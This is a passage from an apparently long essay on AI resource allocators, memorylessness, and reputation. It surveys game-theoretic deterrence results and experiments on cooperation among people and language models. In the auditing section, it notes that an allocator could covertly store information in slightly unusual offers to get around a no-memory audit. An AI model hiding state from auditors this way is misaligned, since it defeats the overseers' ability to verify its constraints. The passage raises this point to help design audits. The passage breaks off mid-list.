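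Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling studied a much simpler system of this kind in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. A cart drives back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point, but cannot see whether it is loaded. Its policy is memoryless, but it can set and clear one external bit, which it sees along with its surroundings. It sets the bit when it unloads, drives towards the loading point while the bit is set, and clears it on arrival. Together, the policy and the bit behave as if they had memory. A rule requiring an AI agent to be memoryless therefore has to cover the model and everything it can write to and later read.

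### Anonymity and memorylessness are independent

An allocator can be anonymous without being memoryless, and vice versa. Anonymity concerns how it responds when people trade places, and memorylessness how it responds when the past changes. In these examples, the present state contains only current requests and contributions.

| | Memoryless | Uses the past |
|---|---|---|
| **Anonymous** | Divide the fund in proportion to this round's contributions | Suspend anyone with three violations |
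| **Not anonymous** | Always give account 17 the largest share | Suspend anyone with three violations, except account 17 |

An allocator with both properties is also unlinkable, because shuffling past columns cannot affect a rule that ignores them all. The reverse is not true, since the pooled rule, which held back a slot for every shift that anyone missed last week, is anonymous and unlinkable but uses the group's past.

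### Checking the constraint

Koster and colleagues describe their public fund allocator as having no memory in two senses. It receives no information about past contributions or payouts, and it has no recurrence, meaning that the network passes no internal state from one round to the next. An auditor with access to the system can check both.

An auditor who checks the inputs will catch an obvious record, such as a column of last month's absences, but may miss one with a neutral name, such as "account tier" or "trust level". The auditor therefore has to find out how the platform computes these values. Even data that describe only the present can reveal something about the past. Koster and colleagues point out that their allocator could infer the round number if people's contributions changed over the game.

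Checking for recurrence detects memory inside the network but not information about the past that arrives in its inputs. For the common-pool game, Koster and colleagues trained one allocator with a recurrent memory unit and another without. The one without would pass this check, even though it received each player's previous contribution and its own previous offer to that player. In principle, an allocator could also use those offers to store information. It could mark a player with a slightly unusual offer, read the mark in the next round and renew it, much as the cart uses its bit.

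If an allocator passes both checks, its whole policy may be small enough to inspect. In the public fund game with equal endowments, four players can each contribute from 0 to 10 coins, so each round has 14,641 possible cases. An allocator that remembers all ten rounds could face a 42-digit number of possible histories. Koster and colleagues withheld memory partly to make the policy easier to interpret, which can benefit even people with nothing in their past to hide.

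An auditor who cannot inspect the network can test it by swapping histories. The auditor takes a real case, replaces Ana's past, including any saved notes, with Ben's, keeps every permitted present variable the same and runs the allocator again. If the decision changes, the allocator is not memoryless. Koster and colleagues ran a similar test in the common-pool game, but altered the present state instead, giving their allocator false information about the size of the pool. When they understated it by 90 percent, the allocator made offers about as unequal as those of a proportional rule, which showed that it was responding to pool size.

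If the allocator makes random choices, the auditor needs many runs per history. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the suspension rate from 10 to 15 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs about 700 runs per history. The auditor also cannot try every history. If each week either has a violation or does not, ten weeks give 1,024 possible histories for one rider and about 1.1 trillion for four, so a rule that reacts only to a rare pattern could go undetected. Some swaps also produce impossible cases, such as a rider with a clean record whose balance only a fine could explain, and a model may respond oddly to them.

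The swap test misses proxies because it holds them fixed along with the rest of the present. An auditor could look for proxies by adapting the method of Martin and colleagues, who compare an environment that contains artifacts with a copy in which added noise makes them unreliable. On a delivery platform, the auditor could scramble riders' shift preferences and see whether those with bad old records start to receive more slots. A change would not prove that the allocator had been using preferences to infer past records, since preferences matter for other reasons too. The auditor would also need the old records, so a platform that had deleted them could not run this test.

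## How records sustain cooperation in theory

A record deters cheating if the losses it brings later outweigh the gain from cheating now. How long the record has to last depends on the size of those losses, how reliably the allocator detects cheating, and how much people care about the future.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose someone can gain g by cheating today. If the allocator records an offence, it takes L from that person in each of the next k periods. With a discount factor of d, losing L next period is like losing dL today, losing it the period after is like losing d²L, and so on. The whole penalty is therefore worth

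L(d + d² + … + d^k)

A cheat gets this penalty with probability p, the chance of detection. An honest person gets it with probability q, the chance of a false accusation. Cheating raises the expected penalty only by the difference, so it does not pay if

g ≤ (p − q) L (d + d² + … + d^k)

Suppose g = 10, L = 6 and d = 0.9, with no false accusations. If the allocator catches every cheat, one period of memory gives a penalty of 5.4, which is too small to deter cheating, and two periods give 10.26, which is enough. If it catches only half of all cheats, it needs five periods, because the expected penalty is 9.29 with four and 11.06 with five.

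| Detection rate p | False-accusation rate q | Periods of memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | no length is enough |

The last row of the table follows from discounting. With d = 0.9, the sum d + d² + … never exceeds 9, so even a permanent penalty of 6 per period is worth at most 54 today. If p − q is below 10/54, or about 0.19, a longer memory can't make up for the poor evidence. Noise that a designer adds to records for privacy also reduces p − q.

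False accusations also hurt honest people directly. With q = 0.1 and six periods of memory, an honest person serves an average of 0.6 penalties at a time and loses 3.6 per period. With q = 0.3 and 25 periods, the average loss is 45 per period, which is far too much to impose on honest people to prevent a gain of 10.

The formula assumes that penalties add up, so that a person already serving one can still receive another in full. Suppose instead that overlapping penalties merge, and that detection is certain and memory lasts two periods. Someone caught last period will lose 6 next period whether or not they cheat again. Cheating now adds only a loss of 6 in the period after that, worth 4.86 today, which is too little to deter them.

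A memoryless allocator that acts before it sees any conduct has k = 0, so the right-hand side is zero and any gain makes cheating worthwhile.

The allocator does not have to watch everyone all the time. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that if there is too little information about conduct in each period, relative to the size of the group and the players' patience, people can do little better than act on short-term self-interest. But random auditing, which checks each person with the same probability in every period, makes nearly the best possible use of the information. In the example above, a platform that checks 50 of its 1,000 riders each week has a detection rate of 0.05. Even with a permanent record and no errors, it would have to raise the weekly penalty from 6 to about 22, or check 186 riders a week instead.

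### Why timing matters

An allocator that sees conduct before it pays out can penalise people in the same period. Write L₀ for the amount it can withhold immediately. The condition becomes

g ≤ (p − q)(L₀ + L(d + d² + … + d^k))

and if L₀ is large enough, the allocator needs no memory. In the public fund game, a player who keeps 10 coins while the others give everything gains 6 under the equal split. That player's share of the fund is 12 coins, and an allocator that sees the contributions first can simply withhold it.

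In the common-pool game that Koster and colleagues studied, the allocator instead hands out units before players decide how many to return, so L₀ is zero. When it makes its next offer, the only evidence it can have of a player's generosity is what that player returned earlier, and a memoryless allocator cannot use that evidence.

Designers can sometimes replace a record of conduct with an immediate payment. A platform that assigns shifts in advance could charge a rider for a missed shift on the day, instead of lowering the rider's priority the next week, or it could take a deposit and return it after the shift. But an immediate payment cannot exceed what people have at hand. A rider with 5 euros can't pay a charge of 10, though the platform could collect the same amount over several weeks if it kept a record of the debt.

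Some conduct also comes to light only later. If a repair fails after six months, the allocator needs to know who did it, even if it pays its repairers promptly. But records cannot deter people who are about to leave. In the example where detection is certain, someone with only one period left gains 10 by cheating and faces a penalty worth only 5.4.

### Cooperation among strangers

In the cases discussed so far, an allocator imposes the penalties. Game theorists have also asked whether people can deter one another without an allocator. A community that could do so would have less need for the allocator's records.

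The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. On a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, the payoffs are:

| Your choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −s |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

As before, g is the gain from cheating and s is the loss from cooperating with someone who defects. In each period, every player meets a randomly chosen partner without learning who that partner is or what they did before.

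Cooperation can survive even when people know nothing about their partners' past behaviour. Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed this using contagion strategies, which *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) describes. Everyone cooperates until they meet a defector, and from then on they defect against everyone. If Ana cheats Ben, Ben starts cheating his later partners, who start cheating theirs. The number of defectors can at most double each period, so in a community of 1,000 it takes at least ten periods to reach everyone. Ana will eventually meet people who defect because of what she did, though they have never heard of her. If she is patient enough, this prospect deters her from cheating.

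Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove a much more general result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*. A folk theorem states, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each of them better off than the worst the others could impose. Their version needs no record-keeping or communication, allows some pairs to meet more often than others, and covers almost any game in which players' payoffs can vary independently of one another.

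These results assume that each person remembers their own encounters, so they do not show that cooperation works without memory. They also assume that everyone is rational and patient enough for the size of the group. Kandori thought contagion was fragile because it punishes innocent people and a little noise can destroy cooperation. Ellison found a version that withstands occasional accidental defections, but noted that a single player who always defects would defeat it.

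The deterrence condition helps explain the problem. Suppose a group punishes everyone whenever anyone cheats, and each member slips by accident 1 percent of the time. If Ana cheats, punishment is certain, so p = 1. If she doesn't, the chance of punishment is q, the probability that at least one other member slips. In a group of four, p − q is 0.97. In a group of 100 it is 0.37, and in a group of 1,000 it is practically zero, because punishment is almost certain whatever Ana does. With the numbers used earlier, no length of punishment deters cheating in a group of more than 168.

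A group might instead allow for the usual number of defectors and punish only when there are more. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that this fails too if some people might be "bad types" who always defect and the number of bad types is sufficiently uncertain. A rational player who imitates a bad type raises the number of defectors by one. If n + 1 bad types are about as likely as n, the others can barely tell that this has happened. Δ measures how well they can tell, and is the largest change that one extra bad type makes to the probability of any event defined by the number of bad types. No collective punishment based on the number of defectors can achieve a p − q greater than Δ.

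The draft version of the theorem gives a bound that is easy to calculate. In the prisoner's dilemma, rational players' average payoff is at most Δ(1 + g) divided by the smaller of g and s. If g = s = 1 and each person independently has a 10 percent chance of being a bad type, the results are:

| Group size | Δ | Highest possible average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
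| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Full cooperation would be worth 1. The bound holds however patient people are. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that even perfect observation of everyone's actions would not sustain cooperation in large groups, as long as players cannot direct punishment at particular people. Cooperation fails because players do not know how many bad types there are. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100, a 101st defector would stand out.

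One response is to form smaller groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that, if the gains from trade grow in proportion to group size, the best size under contagion is about one divided by the chance that a person is a bad type. If that chance is 1 percent, the best size is about 100. But 63 percent of groups that size will contain at least one bad type, and cooperation in them will eventually collapse, so smaller groups are a poor substitute for knowing who cheated.

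Even when people can recognise one another, cooperation can fail in a large group because news of a defector spreads slowly. Without communication, cooperation is impossible if the square root of the group's size is very large compared with 1/(1 − d), a rough measure of how many periods ahead people care about. If partners can talk before they act, cooperation is possible if that horizon is long compared with the logarithm of the group's size. For 10,000 people, the square root is 100 and the logarithm is about 9. Players cooperate under this weaker condition by building the record that the anonymous game lacked: each keeps a blacklist of suspected defectors, shares it with each new partner and defects against anyone on it.

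Cooperation depends on the kind of penalty available as well as on the information players have. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) models players who know one another's identities and decide whether to contribute to a public good. If some players never contribute, large groups can sustain contributions when non-contributors can be fined, but not when members can only send money to contributors. Rewards fail because a person who neither contributes nor sends money still does at least as well as the average member. A fine can push that person below the average without hurting everybody else. This result favours an allocator that can withhold shares from particular people over one that relies on members to reward each other.

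### How much a record has to contain

A record need not contain a person's whole history. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) studies a very large population in which strangers meet, see each other's records and play the prisoner's dilemma. In the model, people live a long time on average and the records contain few errors.

If a record shows what a person did and what their partners did to them, cooperation is possible for any values of g and s that make this game a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth achieving. Everyone starts in good standing. Two people cooperate if both are in good standing, and otherwise both defect. A person loses good standing by defecting on a cooperator, but not by defecting on a defector. People in bad standing can regain good standing after enough rounds of mutual defection.

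A first-order record omits what the partner did, so it cannot separate cheating from justified punishment. Suppose each recorded defection costs a person F in the future. They will cooperate with a cooperator only if F is at least g, because they give up g by doing so. They will punish a defector only if F is at most s, because cooperating instead would cost them s now. To have a definite reason to do both, they need

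g < F < s

If g is at least s, no F satisfies this. Clark and colleagues prove that everyone always defecting is then the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which everyone strictly prefers their prescribed action.

When records contain errors, cooperation requires slightly more than g < s. Clark and colleagues also require that no two partners could both do better by coordinating on a different equilibrium of their encounter. Near-complete cooperation is then possible if g < s and either g < 1 or s > g + g²; otherwise there is no cooperation.

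| Gain g | Loss s | Cooperation with first-order records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | near-complete |
| 1.5 | 3 | none |
| 1.5 | 4 | near-complete |

When g is 1 or more, cooperation depends on some people cooperating even with defectors. In the paper's equilibrium, these people are one mark away from permanent bad standing and would rather be cheated than get another mark. Their restraint keeps more people out of bad standing, so others have fewer defectors to punish.

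Image scoring, which judges people only by whether they helped, falls exactly on the boundary. Suppose helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 2. Refusing saves 1 whether or not the recipient helps in return, so g = s = 1. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) points out that a person will help people with good images and refuse those with bad ones only if indifferent between helping and refusing. People help everyone if a good image is worth slightly more than the cost of helping, and nobody if it is worth slightly less.

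They also examine a simple rule that tolerates a fixed number of recorded defections and then treats the person as bad forever, much like a platform that suspends anyone with three violations. If that number is too low, honest people accumulate errors until almost nobody is in good standing. With a 5 percent error rate, an honest person collects three false marks in 60 periods on average. If the number is too high, someone with a clean record can cheat several times without consequence. With long lives and few errors, the rule can sustain some cooperation if g < s/(1 + s), and the share of people in good standing is then at most s/(1 + s). For g = 0.5, that maximum is about 71 percent when s = 2.5. When s = 0.8, the rule fails, although the more complicated strategies of the 2021 paper succeed.

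These payoff conditions are less of a problem for an allocator than for a community. They arise because people punish by defecting, which goes on the punisher's own record. An allocator that cuts a cheat's share has no record of its own to protect. The conditions matter more on platforms where users decide whether to help each other or deal honestly. Clark and colleagues cite eBay as a platform with first-order records and Airbnb as one where users can also look up how a user's past partners behaved.

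First-order records suffice for any values of g and s if people can refuse to deal. Refusing leaves both sides with less than mutual cooperation would, so nobody wants to refuse a cooperator. The record can therefore count only cheating and leave refusals unpunished. A platform loses this advantage if it records refusals and broken promises as the same thing.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when accidents are frequent. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) models joint projects that can fail even when both partners cooperate, and always fail if either defects. People see their partners' past successes and failures, but not who caused a failure. With g = 0.4, at most 83 percent of pairs cooperate if a project has a 90 percent chance of success when both partners cooperate, and none do if that chance is 80 percent. Cooperation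 between fixed partners declines more slowly as noise increases, because a failure in a community can spread defection to people who had nothing to do with it.

### Identities that people can shed

A record deters bad behaviour only if it stays with the person. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who joined an online support group and pretended to have an eating disorder. After the group found her out, she joined other groups with new stories, the last known being that she was dying of AIDS.

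The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the extra gain from cheating (g) and the loss from being cheated (s) both equal 1. Every identifier has a public history, and newcomers replace the fraction α of players who leave each period. If identifiers are permanent, one period of punishment is enough to deter cheating. A player who cheats gains 1 today but must cooperate next period while the partner defects, which yields −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. The probability of remaining in the game, 1 − α, acts as the discount factor, so punishment deters cheating when 1 ≤ 2(1 − α). Full cooperation is therefore possible as long as no more than half the players leave each period.

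If new identifiers are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. No penalty can then be worse than the treatment newcomers get, because anyone facing a worse one would change names. To deter cheating, the community therefore has to treat newcomers badly. If a cheat gains 10 and is always detected, every honest newcomer must give up at least 10 before others treat them as an established member. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues, and they prove that in a large population with a few mistakes or malicious players, no other arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation.

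Entry fees are an alternative to mistreating newcomers, since a cheat who wants a new name has to pay again. Unlike mistreatment, a fee isn't wasted, because someone else receives the money, but it keeps out people who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once per community. An issuer checks that nobody gets two, and encryption hides the link to the person's real name.

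People can also keep their names and remove the bad entries from their records. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, gives the example of sellers who bribe or threaten customers to withdraw bad reviews, and cites a finding that only 0.07 percent of eBay reviews were negative although many more buyers were dissatisfied. In Pei's model, players choose after each encounter whether the resulting signal enters their record. Other players cannot see which signals a player erased or how old that player is.

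Long records of good conduct can fail to deter cheating when people can erase the evidence, even if nobody can fake an entry. Good entries are worth earning only while they improve a person's prospects. Suppose the best possible record is worth 100 more than an empty one, and earning each good entry means giving up 10. At most ten entries are then worth earning. Someone who stays for 1,000 periods can earn those ten and then cheat for most of the rest, erasing the evidence each time. Pei proves that when lifespans are long enough, people almost always cheat in every equilibrium. The result requires that others' behaviour cannot determine which signals about a person are possible, which is true of every first-order record.

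Shorter lives can make some cooperation possible. In one equilibrium, people whose records show no cooperation cooperate with those whose records show some, who in turn defect against everybody. This equilibrium requires g > s, the opposite of what first-order records need when nobody can erase them, and it never produces near-complete cooperation.

An allocator avoids this problem if it writes the records itself and the people in them cannot edit them. A portable reputation file would bring the problem back if its owner could delete entries. Deleting everyone's entries after the same period would not, because it gives no special advantage to people with something to hide.

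### Agents that can be copied

New identities can be even easier to create for software agents. An operator who can start a fresh copy of an agent under a new account need not care what happens to the old one. Friedman and Resnick's argument suggests that an allocator that keeps a separate record for each account will have to distrust all new agents, including honest ones. An agent that exists for a single task cannot be penalised later, so the allocator has to attach the record to the operator, who can still be penalised.

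Giving each operator a single, permanent identifier could work if the issuer can stop one company from registering as fifty. If it can't, the allocator can require a deposit for each agent and keep it when the agent is caught cheating. If an agent gains 10 by cheating and is caught half the time, the deposit must be at least 20 to deter cheating. A large company can post that deposit for a thousand agents more easily than a student can for one.

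Copying makes records more useful for selection. If a hundred copies run the same model with the same instructions and tools, an allocator can pool their records and learn how they behave much faster than it could from one copy's record. The pooled record is much weaker evidence about a copy after its operator changes its instructions, so an allocator that relies on it has to know when instructions change.

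## Experiments on reputation with people and AI agents

In most repeated games where a record can sustain cooperation, everyone cheating is also an equilibrium. Theory therefore can't predict how much cooperation a record will produce. Experimenters can measure it by letting some groups see past conduct, hiding it from others and comparing how much the groups cooperate.

### Strangers with and without names

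In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009), 160 students played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Each round, a computer randomly paired the members of each group. Two cooperators earned 25 points each, and two defectors earned 10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator earned 5. After every round the game had a 95 percent chance of continuing, which made full cooperation an equilibrium in all four versions of the experiment. Each version had 40 students, who formed 50 groups over five games.

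| What players could see and do | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| See only their own partner's action, without names | 59.5% |
| See everyone's past actions, without names | 58.6% |
| See only their own partner's action, without names, and pay 5 points to take 10 from that partner | 74.2% |
| See everyone's past actions, with names | 81.5% |

The second version showed players the group's past but gave them no way to link it to individuals, which is the information an unlinkable allocator has. This did not increase cooperation, but adding names raised it by 23 percentage points. Each act of cooperation in this game adds 15 points to the pair's total whatever the other player does, so we can convert cooperation into earnings. Players earn an average of 22.2 points per round with names and 18.8 without, a loss of about 15 percent.

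The names seem to have helped mainly by making direct reciprocity possible, rather than through reputation. Students tended to defect against people who had cheated them personally and to ignore what a partner had done to others. They were also reluctant to punish the whole group for one person's defection, although in theory this was the strongest threat available to them.

Strangers in this experiment cooperated unusually often. In an earlier experiment that Camera and Casari cite, with groups of 6 to 14, strangers cooperated only 6.3 percent of the time. Camera and Casari attribute the difference to their own experiment's smaller groups, longer games and more generous rewards for cooperating. Cooperation without names also rose with practice, from 55 percent in the first two games to 67 percent in the last two. But in *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies* (2012), Camera, Casari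 and Bigoni found that experience did not improve coordination on cooperative strategies, so we should not assume that people would learn to manage without records.

### Feedback from strangers and experience with partners

Online markets depend on buyers caring how a seller treated other people. In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) tested whether buyers do care, using 144 students over 30 rounds. A buyer could keep 35 cents or send it to a seller for an item worth 50 cents to the buyer. The item cost the seller 20 cents to supply. If the seller shipped it, both ended the round with 50 cents. If the seller kept the money without shipping, the seller ended with 70 cents and the buyer with nothing.

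The experiment had three markets, with 48 students in each. In the strangers market, no buyer met the same seller twice, and buyers knew nothing about a seller's past. The feedback market matched people in the same way but showed buyers the seller's complete shipping history. In the partners market, the same two people dealt with each other throughout. Buyers chose to buy 37 percent of the time in the strangers market, 56 percent in the feedback market and 83 percent in the partners market. Completed trades, which also require the seller to ship, were 2.8 times as common with feedback as among strangers, and 1.8 times as common among partners as with feedback.

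A record of conduct towards others helped a great deal, but less than a continuing relationship. *The Interplay between Competition and Feedback in Online Trading Networks* (2007) reproduced the advantage of continuing relationships. In further tests of this kind, each buyer could also choose between two sellers, and the advantage largely disappeared. A record is more useful to a buyer who can choose another seller.

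Evidence from real markets supports the same conclusion. Bolton and colleagues cite data from the auction site eBay, where 89 percent of encounters over five months were between people who dealt with each other only once. Sellers with good reputations were more likely to sell their goods, and several studies found that they also got higher prices. This evidence is weaker than the experiment, because sellers with good reputations may do better for other reasons, such as taking better photographs.

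### Seeing a record and being seen

Making conduct visible introduces both selection and incentive, because people can see others' records and know that others will see theirs. Camera and Casari's named version introduced the two together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 23-point difference came from each.

In the feedback market, buyers bought 65 percent of the time from a seller who had shipped the last order and 33 percent of the time from one who had not. They were right to discriminate, because buying from the first kind of seller left them with 40 cents on average and buying from the second left them with 17, compared with 35 for not buying at all. Being seen also seems to have encouraged sellers to ship when they had future sales to lose. In the last two rounds, when they had few or none, shipping collapsed even though their histories were still on the screen. Some sellers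 still shipped, so fear of losing business was not the only reason people were honest.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in language models. Five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, played single-round prisoner's dilemmas with strangers. The researchers varied the stranger's public score and whether they told the model that its own choice would go on a public record. Across the models, there were 1,000 trials of each type.

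| Increase in cooperation, in percentage points | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Partner has a high score rather than a low one | 53 | 37 |
| Model's own choice is public rather than private | 12 | 4 |

Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, while the instruction-tuned models were trained mainly to follow requests. Both types responded much more to their partner's record than to the prospect of having a record themselves. The experiment probably understates the effect of that prospect, since each game ended after one round and no later partner used the record. Still, an allocator that announces it is recording behaviour should not assume that the announcement will make an AI agent behave better.

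The two effects can also work against each other. If members of a group know that others are watching, selfish people may contribute early to look generous and free ride later, so early contributions are a poor guide to who is generous. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2009), in *Secret Santa*, argue that a group can avoid this by hiding individual contributions and showing only the average. Selfish people then have no reason to pretend, and the group learns its true mix of members. A laboratory test used a public fund game with two stages and a chance to exclude people in between. Groups with an anonymous first stage cooperated more in the second stage, and earned more, than groups that could see who had given what. This is the best experimental argument for hiding conduct to improve results, but it applies to a group deciding how far its members can trust one another, and is of little use to an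 allocator deciding about one person.

### Language models with repeated play and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting language models to cooperate, using six models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. Under repeated play, a model faced the same opponents throughout and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, it met new opponents every round and saw what they had done in their last three rounds. A fuller version of the reputation record also showed how those opponents' past opponents had behaved. The researchers calculated payoffs assuming an 80 percent chance of another round.

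The experiment used four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, and another was the public goods game, a three-player game similar to the public fund game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. Both receive the lower price, with a 2-dollar bonus for the player who named it and a 2-dollar penalty for the other. The table converts average payoffs to a scale on which universal defection is 0 and full cooperation is 100.

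| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, no record | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repeated play | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, opponent's own acts | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |

On average, reputation produced about half the gain that repeated play did, but the effect varied widely between games. A simple record achieved two-thirds of the possible gain in the trust game, which most resembles buying from a stranger online, but none in the traveler's dilemma. Bolton and colleagues also found, in experiments with people, that repeated play helped more than reputation.

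The fuller record did worse in all four games, even though it lets players tell justified defection from cheating. I would not make too much of this, because when Tewolde and colleagues reran the prisoner's dilemma with four other settings for the length of the record and the chance of another round, the fuller record did better in two of them. Models also cooperated slightly more when they were shown two past rounds than when they were shown three or four, perhaps because they handle long histories badly.

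Surprisingly, models cooperated less with opponents who had cooperated in the last round than with opponents who had no history. Opponents have no history only in the first round, so this difference may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation as the game goes on. Models cooperated least with opponents who had just defected, defecting against them 80 to 100 percent of the time. The models used the records mainly to punish defection, and a record of cooperation did little to make them cooperate more.

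### Gossip between agents

Records in words may work better. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), self-interested agents played a donation game in which one agent could give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. No pair met twice. In one version, the recipient then sent everyone a message about how the donor had behaved, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

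Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models, running each five times. Without gossip, six of them never cooperated and the most cooperative did so 36 percent of the time. With gossip, all eight cooperated more, between 60 and 100 percent of the time, though results for some models varied widely between runs.

Zhu and colleagues added two colluders who always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents, who could check the gossip against their own experience, still earned more than the colluders. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 without explaining which number was good. Even with the explanation, several models did worse than with full messages. The value of a record therefore depends partly on a shared understanding of what its entries mean.

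When the game had a known last round, reasoning models mostly defected despite the gossip, as theory predicts. They also cooperated more when future payoffs counted for more. Tewolde and colleagues found the opposite in a prisoner's dilemma with reputation, where models cooperated less when another round was more likely. The two experiments used different games, models and instructions, so we can't tell from them which pattern is typical.

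Small changes in setup can greatly change how agents behave. Jung and colleagues added one sentence reminding a reasoning model that the best move in a single round may not maximise its total score. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The training method matters too. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) found that standard methods for learning by trial and error produced agents that ignored reputation altogether. A method that traced how each act would affect the way others later treated the agent reached 99 percent of the full-cooperation payoff. However, the agent's partners followed fixed rules, so the result does not show that a whole population of such agents would learn to cooperate.

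### Language models as judges

An AI allocator may have to judge people's conduct as well as respond to others' judgements of it. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate players in a three-person public goods game as good or bad, with 50 runs for each combination of act and reputations. Given only the basic facts, both models rated players who contributed as good and those who held back as bad, almost regardless of the other players' reputations, which is close to the rule known as image scoring.

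Wei and colleagues then told the models that holding back can be a justified response to free riders. The models became more willing to approve of holding back when both other players had bad reputations, but seldom approved when only one did. Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving" because, in their theory, cooperation is stable only if good players stop contributing as soon as one member of their group is bad.

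An allocator that can exclude only the free rider doesn't need that standard. More worryingly, the models gave bad marks to people who had good reason to refuse. A language model rating freelancers might mark down someone who turned away a client known for not paying. The Bologna court found the same fault in Deliveroo's score, but a language model, unlike that score, could have read the person's explanation.

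### Penalties that need no record

Two of these experiments also tested incentives that work without any memory of past conduct. In Camera and Casari's third version, players could fine a partner immediately, without knowing who the partner was. Cooperation reached 74.2 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 81.5 percent with named histories. But each fine destroyed 15 points, as many as one more act of cooperation adds, so the cooperation rate overstates how well these groups did.

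Tewolde and colleagues let models propose and vote on contracts, under which players pay each other according to what they do in the current round. Contracts achieved 80 percent of the possible gain, compared with 59 percent for repeated play and 32 percent for the better kind of reputation. A mediator, which acts for every player who delegates to it and can cooperate or not depending on which players have delegated, achieved 70 percent. Contracts and mediators, the most effective arrangements for these models, do not use players' past behaviour.

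This is good evidence that cooperation doesn't always need a record of past behaviour, but it covers only cases where someone can observe behaviour in time to reward it.

### From peers to a central allocator

In most of these experiments, peers judge each other, and a central allocator could make better use of the same records. In the feedback market, buyers ended up with an average of 31 cents if they bought from a newcomer and 35 cents if they didn't buy. Each buyer therefore did better to let someone else try the newcomer first, although everyone benefited from finding out who was honest. An allocator that makes all the decisions benefits later from what it learns, so it can accept the initial losses from trying newcomers.

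An AI allocator can also apply a record consistently. Buyers in the feedback market bought from a seller who had shipped the last order about 67 percent of the time if their own last purchase had gone well, but 58 percent if another seller had cheated them, so honest sellers lost business because of someone else's dishonesty. An allocator has no such reason to treat two workers with the same record differently.

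A worker who deals with one platform every week is in some ways more like a trader in the partners market than one in the feedback market. But workers and platforms rarely swap roles. Bolton's partners took turns as buyer and seller, so a person who cheated soon had to trust the person they had cheated.

Real allocators may not have records as accurate as those in the experiments. Bolton's computer reported every shipment correctly, whereas eBay buyers left feedback only about half the time. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels describe how traders retaliate against negative reviews, which discourages people from writing them and makes markets less efficient. An allocator that relies on customers' ratings inherits these distortions, and even one that avoids them by logging conduct itself may not record the reasons for that conduct. In the laboratory, nobody failed to ship for an excusable reason,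 such as a child's illness. The experiments therefore measure how well records deter deliberate cheating, but include almost none of the unfair punishment that records cause elsewhere.

These experiments also provide very little evidence about the effects of keeping records for years. Bolton's students finished their 30 rounds in one session, and Camera and Casari's played for about two and a half hours. A student who cheated in round 3 might have lost a few dollars by round 30, but the experiments did not test whether a record of cheating would make it harder to find work five years later.

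## AI allocators tested with and without memory

In most of those experiments, the players judged one another. In two studies at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, researchers instead trained a central allocator that divided money among groups of four people. In the public fund game, the allocator had no memory. In the common-pool game, it could retain information from the whole game, and the researchers also trained a version without that ability. That version offers the most direct evidence so far of what an AI allocator loses when it cannot look far back.

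### An allocator trained to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the public fund study, describes the five steps the researchers used to train the allocator to be popular.

1. They collected about 4,000 sets of pilot data from people playing the game under various rules.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate those people. These virtual players had memory, so they could respond to earlier rounds even though the allocator could not.
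3. They gave the virtual players a voting rule based on payouts relative to endowments. If one allocator paid a player one endowment more than its rival over a whole game, the player voted for it about 80 percent of the time.
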